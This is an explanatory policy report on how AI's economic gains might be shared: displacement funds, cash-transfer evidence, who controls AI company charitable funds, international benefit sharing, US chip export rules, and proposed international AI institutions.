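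The New Indian Express quotes Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University: "the harder challenge may be identifying who has been affected by AI". Most of America's missing office jobs are ones that employers never filled, so a graduate who can't find a first job has no dismissal letter to show an assessor. A translator may still have clients but earn half as much from each. And when a company with falling sales buys AI software and dismisses 100 people, even its managers may not know how many would have lost their jobs anyway.

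The United States has tried something similar for workers who lost jobs to imports. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, groups of workers petitioned the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether imports were to blame. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Benjamin Hyman (2018) found that some investigators were consistently more lenient than others, so a worker's chances depended partly on which investigator handled the petition. He estimated that approval raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 in total over the next ten years. Job losses would be harder to attribute to AI than to imports, because AI doesn't leave customs records.

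A fund can pay anyone whose income falls below a certain level, without having to establish the cause. The graduate would qualify. Tax offices already have most of the information they would need. People would lose part of the payment as they earned more, which discourages work, though that matters less when there is little work to find.

Equal payments have a political advantage because every voter has a reason to defend them. Alaska has paid its residents an equal dividend since 1982, while Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance, which targeted workers displaced by trade, lapse in 2022. Targeting also achieves less as more people lose work. If AI had displaced 100 million Americans, even a test that identified them perfectly would give each of them only $100 from the $10 billion.

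### Cash, public services, free AI or shares

Cash lets people buy what they need most, which they usually know better than a fund's staff do. But nobody can buy a clinic for a small town with a $29 share. If the fund spent the $10 billion on public services instead, it could pay 100,000 nurses or teachers $100,000 each for a year. Gene Sperling prefers public services to checks because they also create jobs. They depend on a competent agency, though, and people who live far from a clinic get nothing from it.

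A developer could also give away access to its AI. Sam Altman suggested in a 2024 podcast interview that everyone might receive a slice of a future model's computing power, to use, sell or donate. Free access could be very valuable to somebody starting a business, but people can't use it to pay rent unless they can sell it. It also lets a company exaggerate its generosity. If a developer gives 10 million people a $20 monthly subscription that costs it $5 to provide, it can announce a gift of $2.4 billion a year while spending $600 million, and some recipients will later become paying customers. The OpenAI Foundation has avoided this problem in its community grants by letting recipients use any company's tools or none (*Supporting Communities*, 2026).

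Giving people shares spreads ownership as well as income. The largest attempt so far is Elon Musk's promise in October 2026 to give every American child one SpaceX share. KSL's *Musk pledges go give a share of his SpaceX company* valued the pledge at about $10.7 billion.

On 25 November, SpaceX said it would put one new share into every child's "currently active" Trump Account and that Musk would match it with one of his own. Lin (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* that two shares for each of nearly 70 million accounts would be worth almost $18 billion, or about $255 per child. Musk said the company would transfer its shares in December. He plans to transfer his own in June 2027, when a restriction on selling them ends. He has also promised another share every year but has not explained how that would work.

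SpaceX is creating new shares for its half of the gift, so it spends no cash. This reduces every existing owner's stake by about 0.5%, and Musk bears nearly half of the cost because he owns about 45% of the company. He keeps roughly 82% of the votes, so the children's small stake will give them practically no say in SpaceX.

Even a gift to "all kids" needs rules for who receives it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Free SpaceX Shares* points out that more than 60 million of the accounts came from automatic enrollment and that SpaceX hasn't defined "active". If the company excluded automatic accounts, fewer than 10 million children would benefit, and the gift of two shares per child would be worth less than $2.6 billion in total. A child also needs a valid Social Security number to have an account.

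Families generally can't sell donated shares for five years, or until the account's childhood period ends if that comes sooner. This stops the poorest families from selling first, but it also keeps them from using the money in an emergency. The value of each child's gift depends on one company's share price, which fell 13% between Musk's October promise and SpaceX's announcement.

### What experiments with cash have found

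OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, ran one of the largest American experiments with unconditional cash. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 similar people to a comparison group that received $50 a month.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payments reduced labor market participation by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' income from other sources fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the comparison group, but their total income, counting both groups' payments, was still about $9,900 a year higher. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the study found no improvement in the quality of their jobs. A companion paper, *Does Income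 Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), found that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the benefit faded by the second.

Alaska's dividend is smaller but goes to nearly every resident, so researchers can't compare Alaskans who get it with Alaskans who don't. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), Jones and Marinescu instead combined other states into a "synthetic Alaska" whose employment had closely followed the real state's before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some Alaskans probably work less, but that everyone's extra spending makes up for this by creating jobs in local shops and restaurants.

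In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly began a much longer trial in 2018. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Universal Basic Income*. The researchers randomly divided 295 villages into four groups and gave every adult in a village the same thing:

| Villages | What each adult received |
|---|---|
| 44 | About $22.50 a month for 12 years |
| 80 | About $22.50 a month for two years |
| 71 | About $500 at once |
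| 100 | Nothing |

After roughly two years, people in the paid villages were working about as much in total as people in the unpaid ones, but many had moved from wage labor to running their own businesses. The lump sum and the 12-year promise led to more new businesses than the two-year payments, even though both monthly groups had received the same amount by then. Many people with the 12-year promise pooled their payments in savings clubs, whose members take turns receiving the whole pot. How long people expect payments to continue therefore affects how they use them, which is a good reason to fix a payout rule years ahead.

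Together, these studies are strong evidence that modest payments don't make most people stop working, which is reassuring for a government that wants to start payments now. They are much less useful for predicting what would happen if AI did most of the work, because everyone in them lived in an economy that still needed workers. Americans in the OpenResearch study had good reason to keep their jobs because they knew the payments would stop after three years. The extra jobs in Alaska existed because people staffed the shops. If machines staffed them, the same spending would mostly benefit the machines' owners.

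These trials also couldn't test whether the payer would keep paying people who had no other income and little bargaining power, because researchers had raised the money in advance and wanted the payments to continue. Alaska's dividend is a closer test because politicians set it each year, but they answer to voters, most of whom also have jobs and pay for services in other ways. The dividend fell by more than two thirds in three years, and someone living entirely on it couldn't have coped.

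### How fast to spend

If a fund pays out 5% of its value every year, the payout can depend heavily on the day the fund is valued. At the share price of 25 November 2026, the stake held by Anthropic's fund was worth about $62.5 billion, and 5% would have been $3.1 billion. Eight days later, 5% would have been $5.2 billion. Alaska reduces such swings by limiting its annual withdrawal to 5% of its fund's average value over five years.

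Waiting to spend the money makes sense if the fund's assets grow faster than the need does. At 10% a year, a dollar becomes $1.61 in five years, so a fund should wait if $1.61 will do more good then than a dollar does now. Waiting might be better when the money is for a disease that will still need a cure in 2031, but almost certainly not when it is for somebody losing their home this year or for research on preventing a disaster that could happen next year.

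The OpenAI Foundation has given away little of its money so far. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning ways to reduce the technology's risks. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) noted that the commitment had no deadline. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing, which shows that the Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or about one dollar for every $4,000 it held.

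Nearly all of that went in a single round of grants to 208 American community groups, including a youth orchestra in Pittsburgh. The Foundation later added $9.5 million, then another $50 million for 163 groups in October 2026. In March 2026, it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

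The $1 billion would be 4% of the original $25 billion commitment if all of it counted, but jobs and community programs fall outside the commitment's two areas. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take at least 25 years to meet the commitment. A private foundation with $167 billion of investment assets would generally have to spend about $8.4 billion a year. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the slow pace especially surprising because Altman expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence.

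Some of the delay is reasonable. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March, and an organization that gave away $7.6 million in 2024 could easily waste $8 billion. Its wealth is almost entirely in shares of a private company, which are harder to sell than listed ones. But those are reasons to spend slowly in the first year or two, and without a timetable for the commitment, outsiders can't tell when the Foundation has fallen behind.

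### Who controls the fund

Large charitable funds in the United States are usually private foundations. A foundation's board picks the recipients, and the foundation must file a public tax return that lists its grants. It must distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year or pay a tax, though it can make up a shortfall the next year.

A foundation can meet its required payout by giving money to organizations its donor still influences. JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) reported that the Musk Foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, more than three quarters of it to another nonprofit that Musk had founded to run schools in Texas. Musk is one of the foundation's three directors.

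Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the 5% rule doesn't apply to it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the legal scholar Ellen Aprill concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring. This status also matters for control because a private foundation and its insiders generally can't together hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock. That limit is meant to stop donors from using charities to run their businesses, but it could also prevent a foundation from governing an AI developer.

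For the Foundation's first round of community grants, outside advisers reviewed more than 3,000 applications and the board made the final decisions, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* (2025). *OpenAI Report Card* notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. They could be tempted to use charitable money for things the company would otherwise have to buy. Not For Private Gain suspects this may have happened with RAISE US, the group that helped count the missing office jobs. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have supported it from their corporate budgets, while OpenAI's contribution came from the Foundation. State attorneys general can challenge misuse of the Foundation's assets, but rejected applicants and the public generally can't.

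Anthropic chose a limited liability company, or LLC, which it wholly owns. Company executives or their appointees can pick the recipients, and no law requires the fund to spend a minimum amount or publish its grants. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political donations. When Anthropic announced the fund in October, it hadn't disclosed the fund's governance, eligibility rules or payment schedule, according to Business Today. It promised more details in the coming months and has announced no grants so far.

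Anthropic says the LLC gives it the flexibility to pay "specific populations" directly. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity couldn't. This advantage is limited, because American charities such as GiveDirectly already give cash to poor people. But a charity can't easily pay people who aren't in need, such as a well-off programmer who has lost a job to AI. Anthropic gets no tax deduction until the fund moves shares to a public charity, so it has a financial reason to favor charities over direct payments.

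Anthropic's larger shareholders are the people best placed to challenge the fund in court, and they would usually prefer it to spend less. A laid-off worker whom the fund overlooked would have no right to appeal unless Anthropic created one.

A public trust would let people whom the company doesn't choose make the decisions. Hawaii has had one for decades, the Office of Hawaiian Affairs, whose nine elected trustees manage money and land for the benefit of Native Hawaiians. Originally only Native Hawaiians could vote for the trustees, but in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) the US Supreme Court ruled that the state couldn't restrict voting by ancestry. All of the state's voters can now vote for the trustees, although most of these voters aren't beneficiaries. Elected overseers of an AI fund would also be tempted to promise bigger checks before each election, so they shouldn't be able to raise the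 payout rate by themselves.

Choosing overseers at random avoids election campaigns. In 2024, the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 residents decide how to give away €25 million of her inheritance. Her team invited 10,000 people at random and selected the 50 to reflect the population. They met over six weekends, heard from experts and divided the money among 77 organizations, and Engelhorn had no veto. Her experiment shows that ordinary people can allocate money this way, at least with a sum one thousandth the size of the OpenAI Foundation's commitment. A panel of 50 can still miss small groups. If 2% of people have a rare disability, a purely random panel has a 36% chance of including none of them. Panelists also depend heavily on whoever picks the experts and writes the briefings.

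| Legal form | Who picks recipients | What it must disclose | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Its board, which the donor may lead | An annual tax return with its grants | Tax authorities and state attorneys general |
| Public charity, such as the OpenAI Foundation | Its board | An annual tax return with its larger grants | Tax authorities and state attorneys general |
| Company-owned LLC, such as Anthropic's fund | The company | Little beyond what the company's investors need to know | Mainly the company's shareholders |
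| Public trust | Elected or randomly chosen overseers | Whatever its founding law requires | Whoever its founding law allows, possibly any citizen |

A company can combine these forms. Anthropic could keep its LLC, let a randomly chosen panel decide on direct payments, and sign a contract that allows an independent charity to sue if the fund spends less than 5% a year. This would be easiest to do now, before anyone depends on the fund's grants.

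## Choosing what to share with other countries

Much of the money that American AI companies and politicians have promised to share would stay in the United States. Elon Musk's SpaceX shares are for American children, and the OpenAI Foundation's first large round of grants went to American community groups. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed fund would pay each American about $820 a year if it paid out 4% of its value annually. The bill covers only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. The same money divided among everyone in the world would come to about $34 each per year. Other governments can tax what their own residents spend on AI, but such a tax raises very little in a country where few people can afford AI.

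Extending AI's economic and social gains to other countries takes a deliberate effort, called benefit sharing, which can provide money, access to AI or the means to build it.

### Where the computers, developers and users are

In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford found data centers specialized for AI in only 32 countries. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters they tracked and China had 15%, though their data covered at most a fifth of the world's total. The leading AI developers are also in these two countries.

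Sales figures can overstate a country's computing power. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but used only 1% of the chips, according to 2025 statistics in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of the rest went directly to other countries. Malaysia does host large data centers, which have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, but many of their customers are foreign.

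The gap in use is smaller. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries and 14.1% elsewhere used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The difference had grown by almost a percentage point in six months. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore led with more than 60%, while the United States was at 28%. A country can evidently use AI heavily without building the best models, as long as its people have money and good internet connections. In Sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023.

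### Chips, access or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides what a country or company could share into the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Each can be shared in ways that leave the giver with very different amounts of power.

| What the giver shares | Speed | Cost to the giver | Risk of misuse | Dependence on the giver | Can the giver withdraw it? |
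|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed in the recipient country | Years | Very high | High | Medium, for repairs and new chips | Not easily |
| Rented computing power | Months | High | Medium | High | Yes |
| Use of a model on the developer's computers | Days | Low to medium | Medium | High | Yes, within hours |
| An open-weight model | Days | Low once the model exists | High if the model is very capable | Low | No |
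| Yearly payments | Months | As much as the giver chooses | Low | High | Yes |
| Shares given outright | Months | As much as the giver chooses | Low | Low | Not easily |

Resources for building AI do the most for a country's independence, but chips, data, training methods and skilled people are of limited use without one another. A university that receives 1,000 chips also needs a steady power supply and engineers who could earn far more abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 figure that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. They suggest, among other things, a shared pool of computing power, like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many countries fund and use together. A pool on rented machines would be quicker to set up than a local chip industry. The provider could also check whether anyone was using it to train a dangerous model, though recipients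 would have to accept this monitoring.

Access to a finished system is much faster to provide, since the developer has already built it. Price can still be a barrier. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, more than a fifth of average annual income in the countries that the World Bank classes as low-income. When Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025, no leading developer charged less in poorer countries. That August, OpenAI introduced a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India for 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. Companies can profit from such discounts, so this kind of sharing may need little government help.

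Hosted access can stop at any time. In June 2026, a US government order cut off users in every country from Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a European Council on Foreign Relations paper for the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding access rights and clauses that guarantee continued service. An open-weight model avoids this risk because the user keeps a copy. But the developer can't recall that copy if someone later finds that the model helps people make weapons.

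Money is the most flexible option, since recipients can spend it on AI or on clean water. It is also the hardest to get in large amounts. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Dennis and colleagues count nearly 700 million people living in extreme poverty. If Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund spent 4% of its peak value of $103 billion on them every year, each would receive about $6 annually. Alternatively, an international body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Like a national fund of AI shares, this would partly insure recipients against AI replacing their workers.

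### How the motive changes the choice

Suppose a donor spends all of its $100 million, the amount the US State Department's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged in 2024, in one country of 20 million people.

A donor whose goal is development would look for whatever improves lives most per dollar. Giving cash would provide only $5 a person, so rural internet connections or an AI tool that helps nurses diagnose malaria might do more good. For that goal, it wouldn't matter much who owned the tool.

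Someone who wants the country to be able to develop and regulate technology according to its own needs (technological self-determination) would care a lot about ownership. They might train 4,000 engineers at $25,000 each, or pay for a model in local languages that the government could keep running if the donor left. The malaria tool might then arrive later and work less well.

A donor with strategic aims wants allies, customers or support for its policies. It might subsidize a recipient's purchases from the donor's own cloud companies if the recipient helps enforce export controls. The recipient could still gain a great deal, but the donor would prefer to share something it can withdraw, because the threat of losing it keeps the recipient cooperative. For someone who wants self-determination, the donor's ability to withdraw the benefit is the main drawback. Dennis and colleagues warn that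 a country could even restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions.

### Sharing widely while holding back dangerous capabilities

The Oxford-led *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025) proposes treating access and safety as parts of one policy. It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what recipient countries need in place before they can use what they receive.

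Under this approach, the safety rules would depend on what a system can do. A crop-disease model could be shared with anyone. A general-purpose model that finds flaws in banking software might be available only through monitored access, with its most dangerous functions blocked. Money could be shared whether or not access to the system is restricted.

This is a sensible way to organize the problem, but it leaves open the hard question of who decides which capabilities are dangerous. If the United States and China decide alone, they can restrict a competitor's product and call it non-proliferation. Many useful capabilities are also hard to separate from harmful ones. For example, a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help people fix or exploit them.

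*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a companion post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests building public AI infrastructure, modeled on India's digital payment system, that would offer partner countries small models, datasets in many languages and computing credits. ("Global Majority" refers roughly to Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.) It also suggests patent pools, in which inventors license their patents together, as drug companies have done for some medicines. The post also calls for a review of the harms and benefits of AI systems already in use in poorer countries, where researchers have documented few of the problems.

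### Sharing in return for safety

A government may also share AI's gains to persuade a rival to stop racing. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers how the United States could do this, for example by offering aid, defensive technology or monitored access to its best models to countries that give up risky projects.

A country does better by joining such an agreement if

pS + R > E

where S is the share it is promised, p is the probability it assigns to being paid, R is the value to it of the lower risk, and E is what it expects to gain from racing.

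Suppose a country has a 10% chance of winning a race for a prize worth $3 trillion. Its project would cost $100 billion, so racing is worth $200 billion on average. The leading country offers it $150 billion over 20 years to stop. If it accepts, the chance of a disaster that would cost it $2 trillion falls from 10% to 6%, which is worth another $80 billion to the country.

| Probability of payment | Expected share | Value of lower risk | Total from joining | Expected gain from racing |
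|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $150 billion | $80 billion | $230 billion | $200 billion |
| 80% | $120 billion | $80 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| 50% | $75 billion | $80 billion | $155 billion | $200 billion |

The country accepts the same offer if it is certain of payment and refuses it if it thinks the chance of payment is below 80%. Both sides lose from the refusal. If a disaster would cost the leader $20 trillion, the drop in risk would have been worth $800 billion to it, more than five times what it offered.

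The leader could promise more, but at a 50% chance of payment it would have to promise over $240 billion, and it would be more tempted to leave a larger bill unpaid. It could instead put part of the money into escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it on agreed terms. If the rest still had a 50% chance of being paid, the country would join if more than $90 billion of the original $150 billion were in escrow and it trusted the third party completely. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also suggests taking small, reversible steps. The rival could pause its project without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the payments stopped.

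These methods might fail when they matter most, because a country with an overwhelming lead in AI might be able to break any promise without consequences. A rival that foresees this has a reason to refuse a deal now. *Sharing the AI Windfall* therefore distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which gives the recipient real strength, such as a say over the most advanced models. A rival as strong as China would probably demand power-sharing before it gave up its own program. Setting out the rival's say in a treaty, including voting rules, is a further problem.

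What the leader shares can also make the country prefer racing to joining the deal. If the leader gave the country chips that raised its chance of winning from 10% to 15%, racing would be worth $350 billion to it, far more than joining. Money or monitored access is a safer incentive.

If the leader in AI pays other countries not to race, the money goes to countries that could build dangerous AI, which are rarely the ones that need money most. Malawi, for example, can't race, so it would gain from accepting almost any payment, but paying it would hardly make the leader safer. Poorer countries would have to bargain with something else. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives the example of India, which has leverage because it is such a large market for American AI companies.

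### The American chip rule

Current American policy restricts what some countries can have while promoting sales to others. Companies headquartered in China couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centers in Southeast Asia grew to meet this demand.

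A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will give certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The 22 are all under American arms embargoes, and they include extremely poor countries such as Haiti and South Sudan. Data centers that already serve such companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

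The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. A Malaysian company therefore needs a license for chips that an American company could bring into Malaysia without one. This makes diversion easier to police but pushes these countries toward relying on American cloud companies.

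Other governments can't easily object. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help the US check how companies there use the chips, and Malaysia's trade minister said data centers should comply. The US Commerce Department may consider import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

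The rule may not survive in its present form. The law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that providing computing power wasn't subject to export rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority to regulate it. Commerce also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

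### American packages and Chinese open models

In November, the Commerce Department also chose 33 groups of companies, from 78 applications, to sell American AI abroad. Each group offers a complete package of chips, data tools, models, security and applications. American officials help the groups but don't guarantee them buyers (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). That help can include faster review of export licenses and priority access to federal credit programs (US Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026).

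The program's motive is strategic. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, applicants had to name their foreign competitors in each target market, and proposals did better where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* reports that Chinese companies such as Huawei have been expanding in Europe and Latin America. Washington has less reason to pay attention to countries that no Chinese supplier is pursuing, and those are likely to be the poorest ones.

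Whether the US AI Exports Program shares any benefits depends on what would have happened without it. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration not to let it become a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. A subsidized loan would share benefits if it let a health ministry buy a system it couldn't otherwise afford. Past support was very small, with America's export bank authorizing nearly $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

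China's most useful contribution is probably its developers' open-weight models. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions. But the largest models need expensive chips to run, and Chinese developers train their models to follow the government's line on sensitive political subjects. They also have no obligation to release the next version openly. If the American chip rule slows these developers down, countries that rely on their free models will be harmed too.

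The Chinese government also offers aid. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 includes support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries, and in 2024 the government promised ten AI training programs by the end of 2025. Its motives are at least partly strategic too.

### What countries agreed in New Delhi

The India-AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first summit in the global AI summit series to take place in a developing country. By March, 92 countries had signed its declaration, according to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries. The declaration calls for sharing AI's benefits equitably and stresses the importance of open-source AI.

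The Oxford researchers hoped for a clause committing the signatories to open-weight models, representative datasets and responsible licensing. Instead, the declaration "takes note" of a separate charter on access to basic AI resources, along with several other voluntary frameworks. AI companies committed to improving understanding of how people use AI and to testing models in more languages. Better testing would help a farmer whose language today's models handle badly, but neither commitment gives anyone money or a right to continued access.

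South Centre credits the summit with putting developing countries' priorities at the center of the discussion, which earlier summits hadn't done. It also calls the declaration's language aspirational and says that much depends on what governments do next.

Also in New Delhi, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to give every country a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. Anthropic's bill for purchases and leases over the next 12 months averages about $3 billion every 16 days. The fund could still train a lot of people, but it wouldn't let many countries build frontier models.

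### Dependence and misuse

Critics in lower-income countries often object to the word "sharing". Their people supply minerals, data and cheap labeling work to AI companies, so they may regard a share of the proceeds as payment. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to a poor record in other fields. Countries have provided genetic material for medical research but usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products, and space exploration has left most nations behind despite the promise that it would benefit all humankind. An editorial in The National (2026) raises the concern that people will come to depend on imported AI that works badly for them, such as facial recognition that makes more mistakes on darker skin.

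The record of aid gives recipient countries another reason for doubt. The Trump administration closed USAID, America's main foreign aid agency, in 2025, and programs that many clinics relied on ended within months. A health service that had replaced scarce doctors with an American AI system could be worse off after losing the system than if it had never adopted it. The new chip rule will also reinforce suspicions of coercion, because a country's cooperation with American enforcement affects whether its companies get licenses.

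Security officials worry about the opposite problem, that givers won't be able to take back what they share. Chips sold to a friendly country can end up serving a Chinese company, and releasing a capable open-weight model to clinics also makes it available to criminals. Having more developers near the frontier could also increase the pressure to test less thoroughly. These concerns are strongest for the most capable systems and much weaker for a malaria tool or a fiber-optic cable, which Dennis and colleagues recommend funding immediately.

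For systems in between, recipients want access that nobody can revoke, and officials want to be able to revoke it. A contract could partly satisfy both. It might let the developer block a specific dangerous function immediately but require a year's notice before ending the whole service. The recipient could also keep an older open-weight model on its own machines as a backup. A clinic could then keep treating patients during a dispute between governments, though perhaps with slower or less accurate software.

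## Designing an international body that lasts

A contract that promises a clinic a year's notice protects the clinic only if somebody can enforce the promise against a foreign company, or against a government that orders the company to break it. An international body could enforce such promises. It could also hold money for poorer countries, write safety rules or own part of an AI project. Its founders need to agree on its task before they can sensibly discuss who joins, who votes and who pays.

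### Choosing a task

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four possible bodies.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Existing model | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Bring experts to agreement about AI's opportunities and risks | The UN's climate science panel | Research on advanced AI is thin, and governments may politicize the findings |
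| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Write safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do | The UN's civil aviation agency | Standards take years to write, and countries need a reason to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build AI systems and supply them to countries that developers serve badly | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | People can misuse powerful systems, and many countries lack the infrastructure to use them |
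| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers models and computing power for safety research | CERN | Developers may not share their models, and the project could draw safety researchers away from them |

Only the Collaborative would distribute benefits directly. It could also encourage countries to join the Governance Organization by offering its technology to those that accept the safety rules.

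The International Atomic Energy Agency both promotes nuclear power and inspects for weapons, which gives countries something in return for letting inspectors in. But a body that combined these two tasks for AI might have to cut off a country's hospitals from AI because its army had refused an inspection.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models. Besides the functions in the table, these models include providing forums for political agreement, coordinating national rules and responding to emergencies. Maas and Villalobos caution that governments now tend to extend existing institutions instead of founding new ones, and that the United States increasingly prefers nonbinding agreements to treaties.

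In 2024, researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention as a way around this. Countries would first sign a general treaty on sharing AI's benefits and managing its risks, then add protocols on particular subjects, which only willing countries would join. The UN's climate convention works this way. Countries signed it within a few years of starting talks because it required little of them, but they have argued for more than three decades over the parts that cost money.

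*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, recommended a global fund for AI in poorer countries, for which António Guterres later sought $3 billion. The fund still didn't exist in July 2026. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said the fund wouldn't be set up before September and that it was too early to discuss figures, according to Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*.

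### What governments have set up so far

The UN has created a scientific panel much like Ho and colleagues' Commission. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The panel published its first report just before governments met in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, explain that the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left out policy recommendations for fear of politicizing the evidence.

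That meeting, on 6 and 7 July, was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly had created it by consensus as a place for every government to discuss cooperation and share practices (United Nations, 2026). It produced a summary by the two co-chairs but no commitments from countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and that the summary calls for investment in computing power, data and skills so that developing countries can shape AI as well as use it.

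Governments had ranked building this kind of capacity first in the written consultations, while most other groups put safety first. The governments also disagreed among themselves. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, notes that the EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on human rights, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China didn't mention them. The scholars think universal access to AI is the one shared theme that could produce real commitments.

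The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, the only further session in its mandate. The scientific panel has a three-year term. Neither can order anyone to do anything. The United States sent only a working-level official to Geneva.

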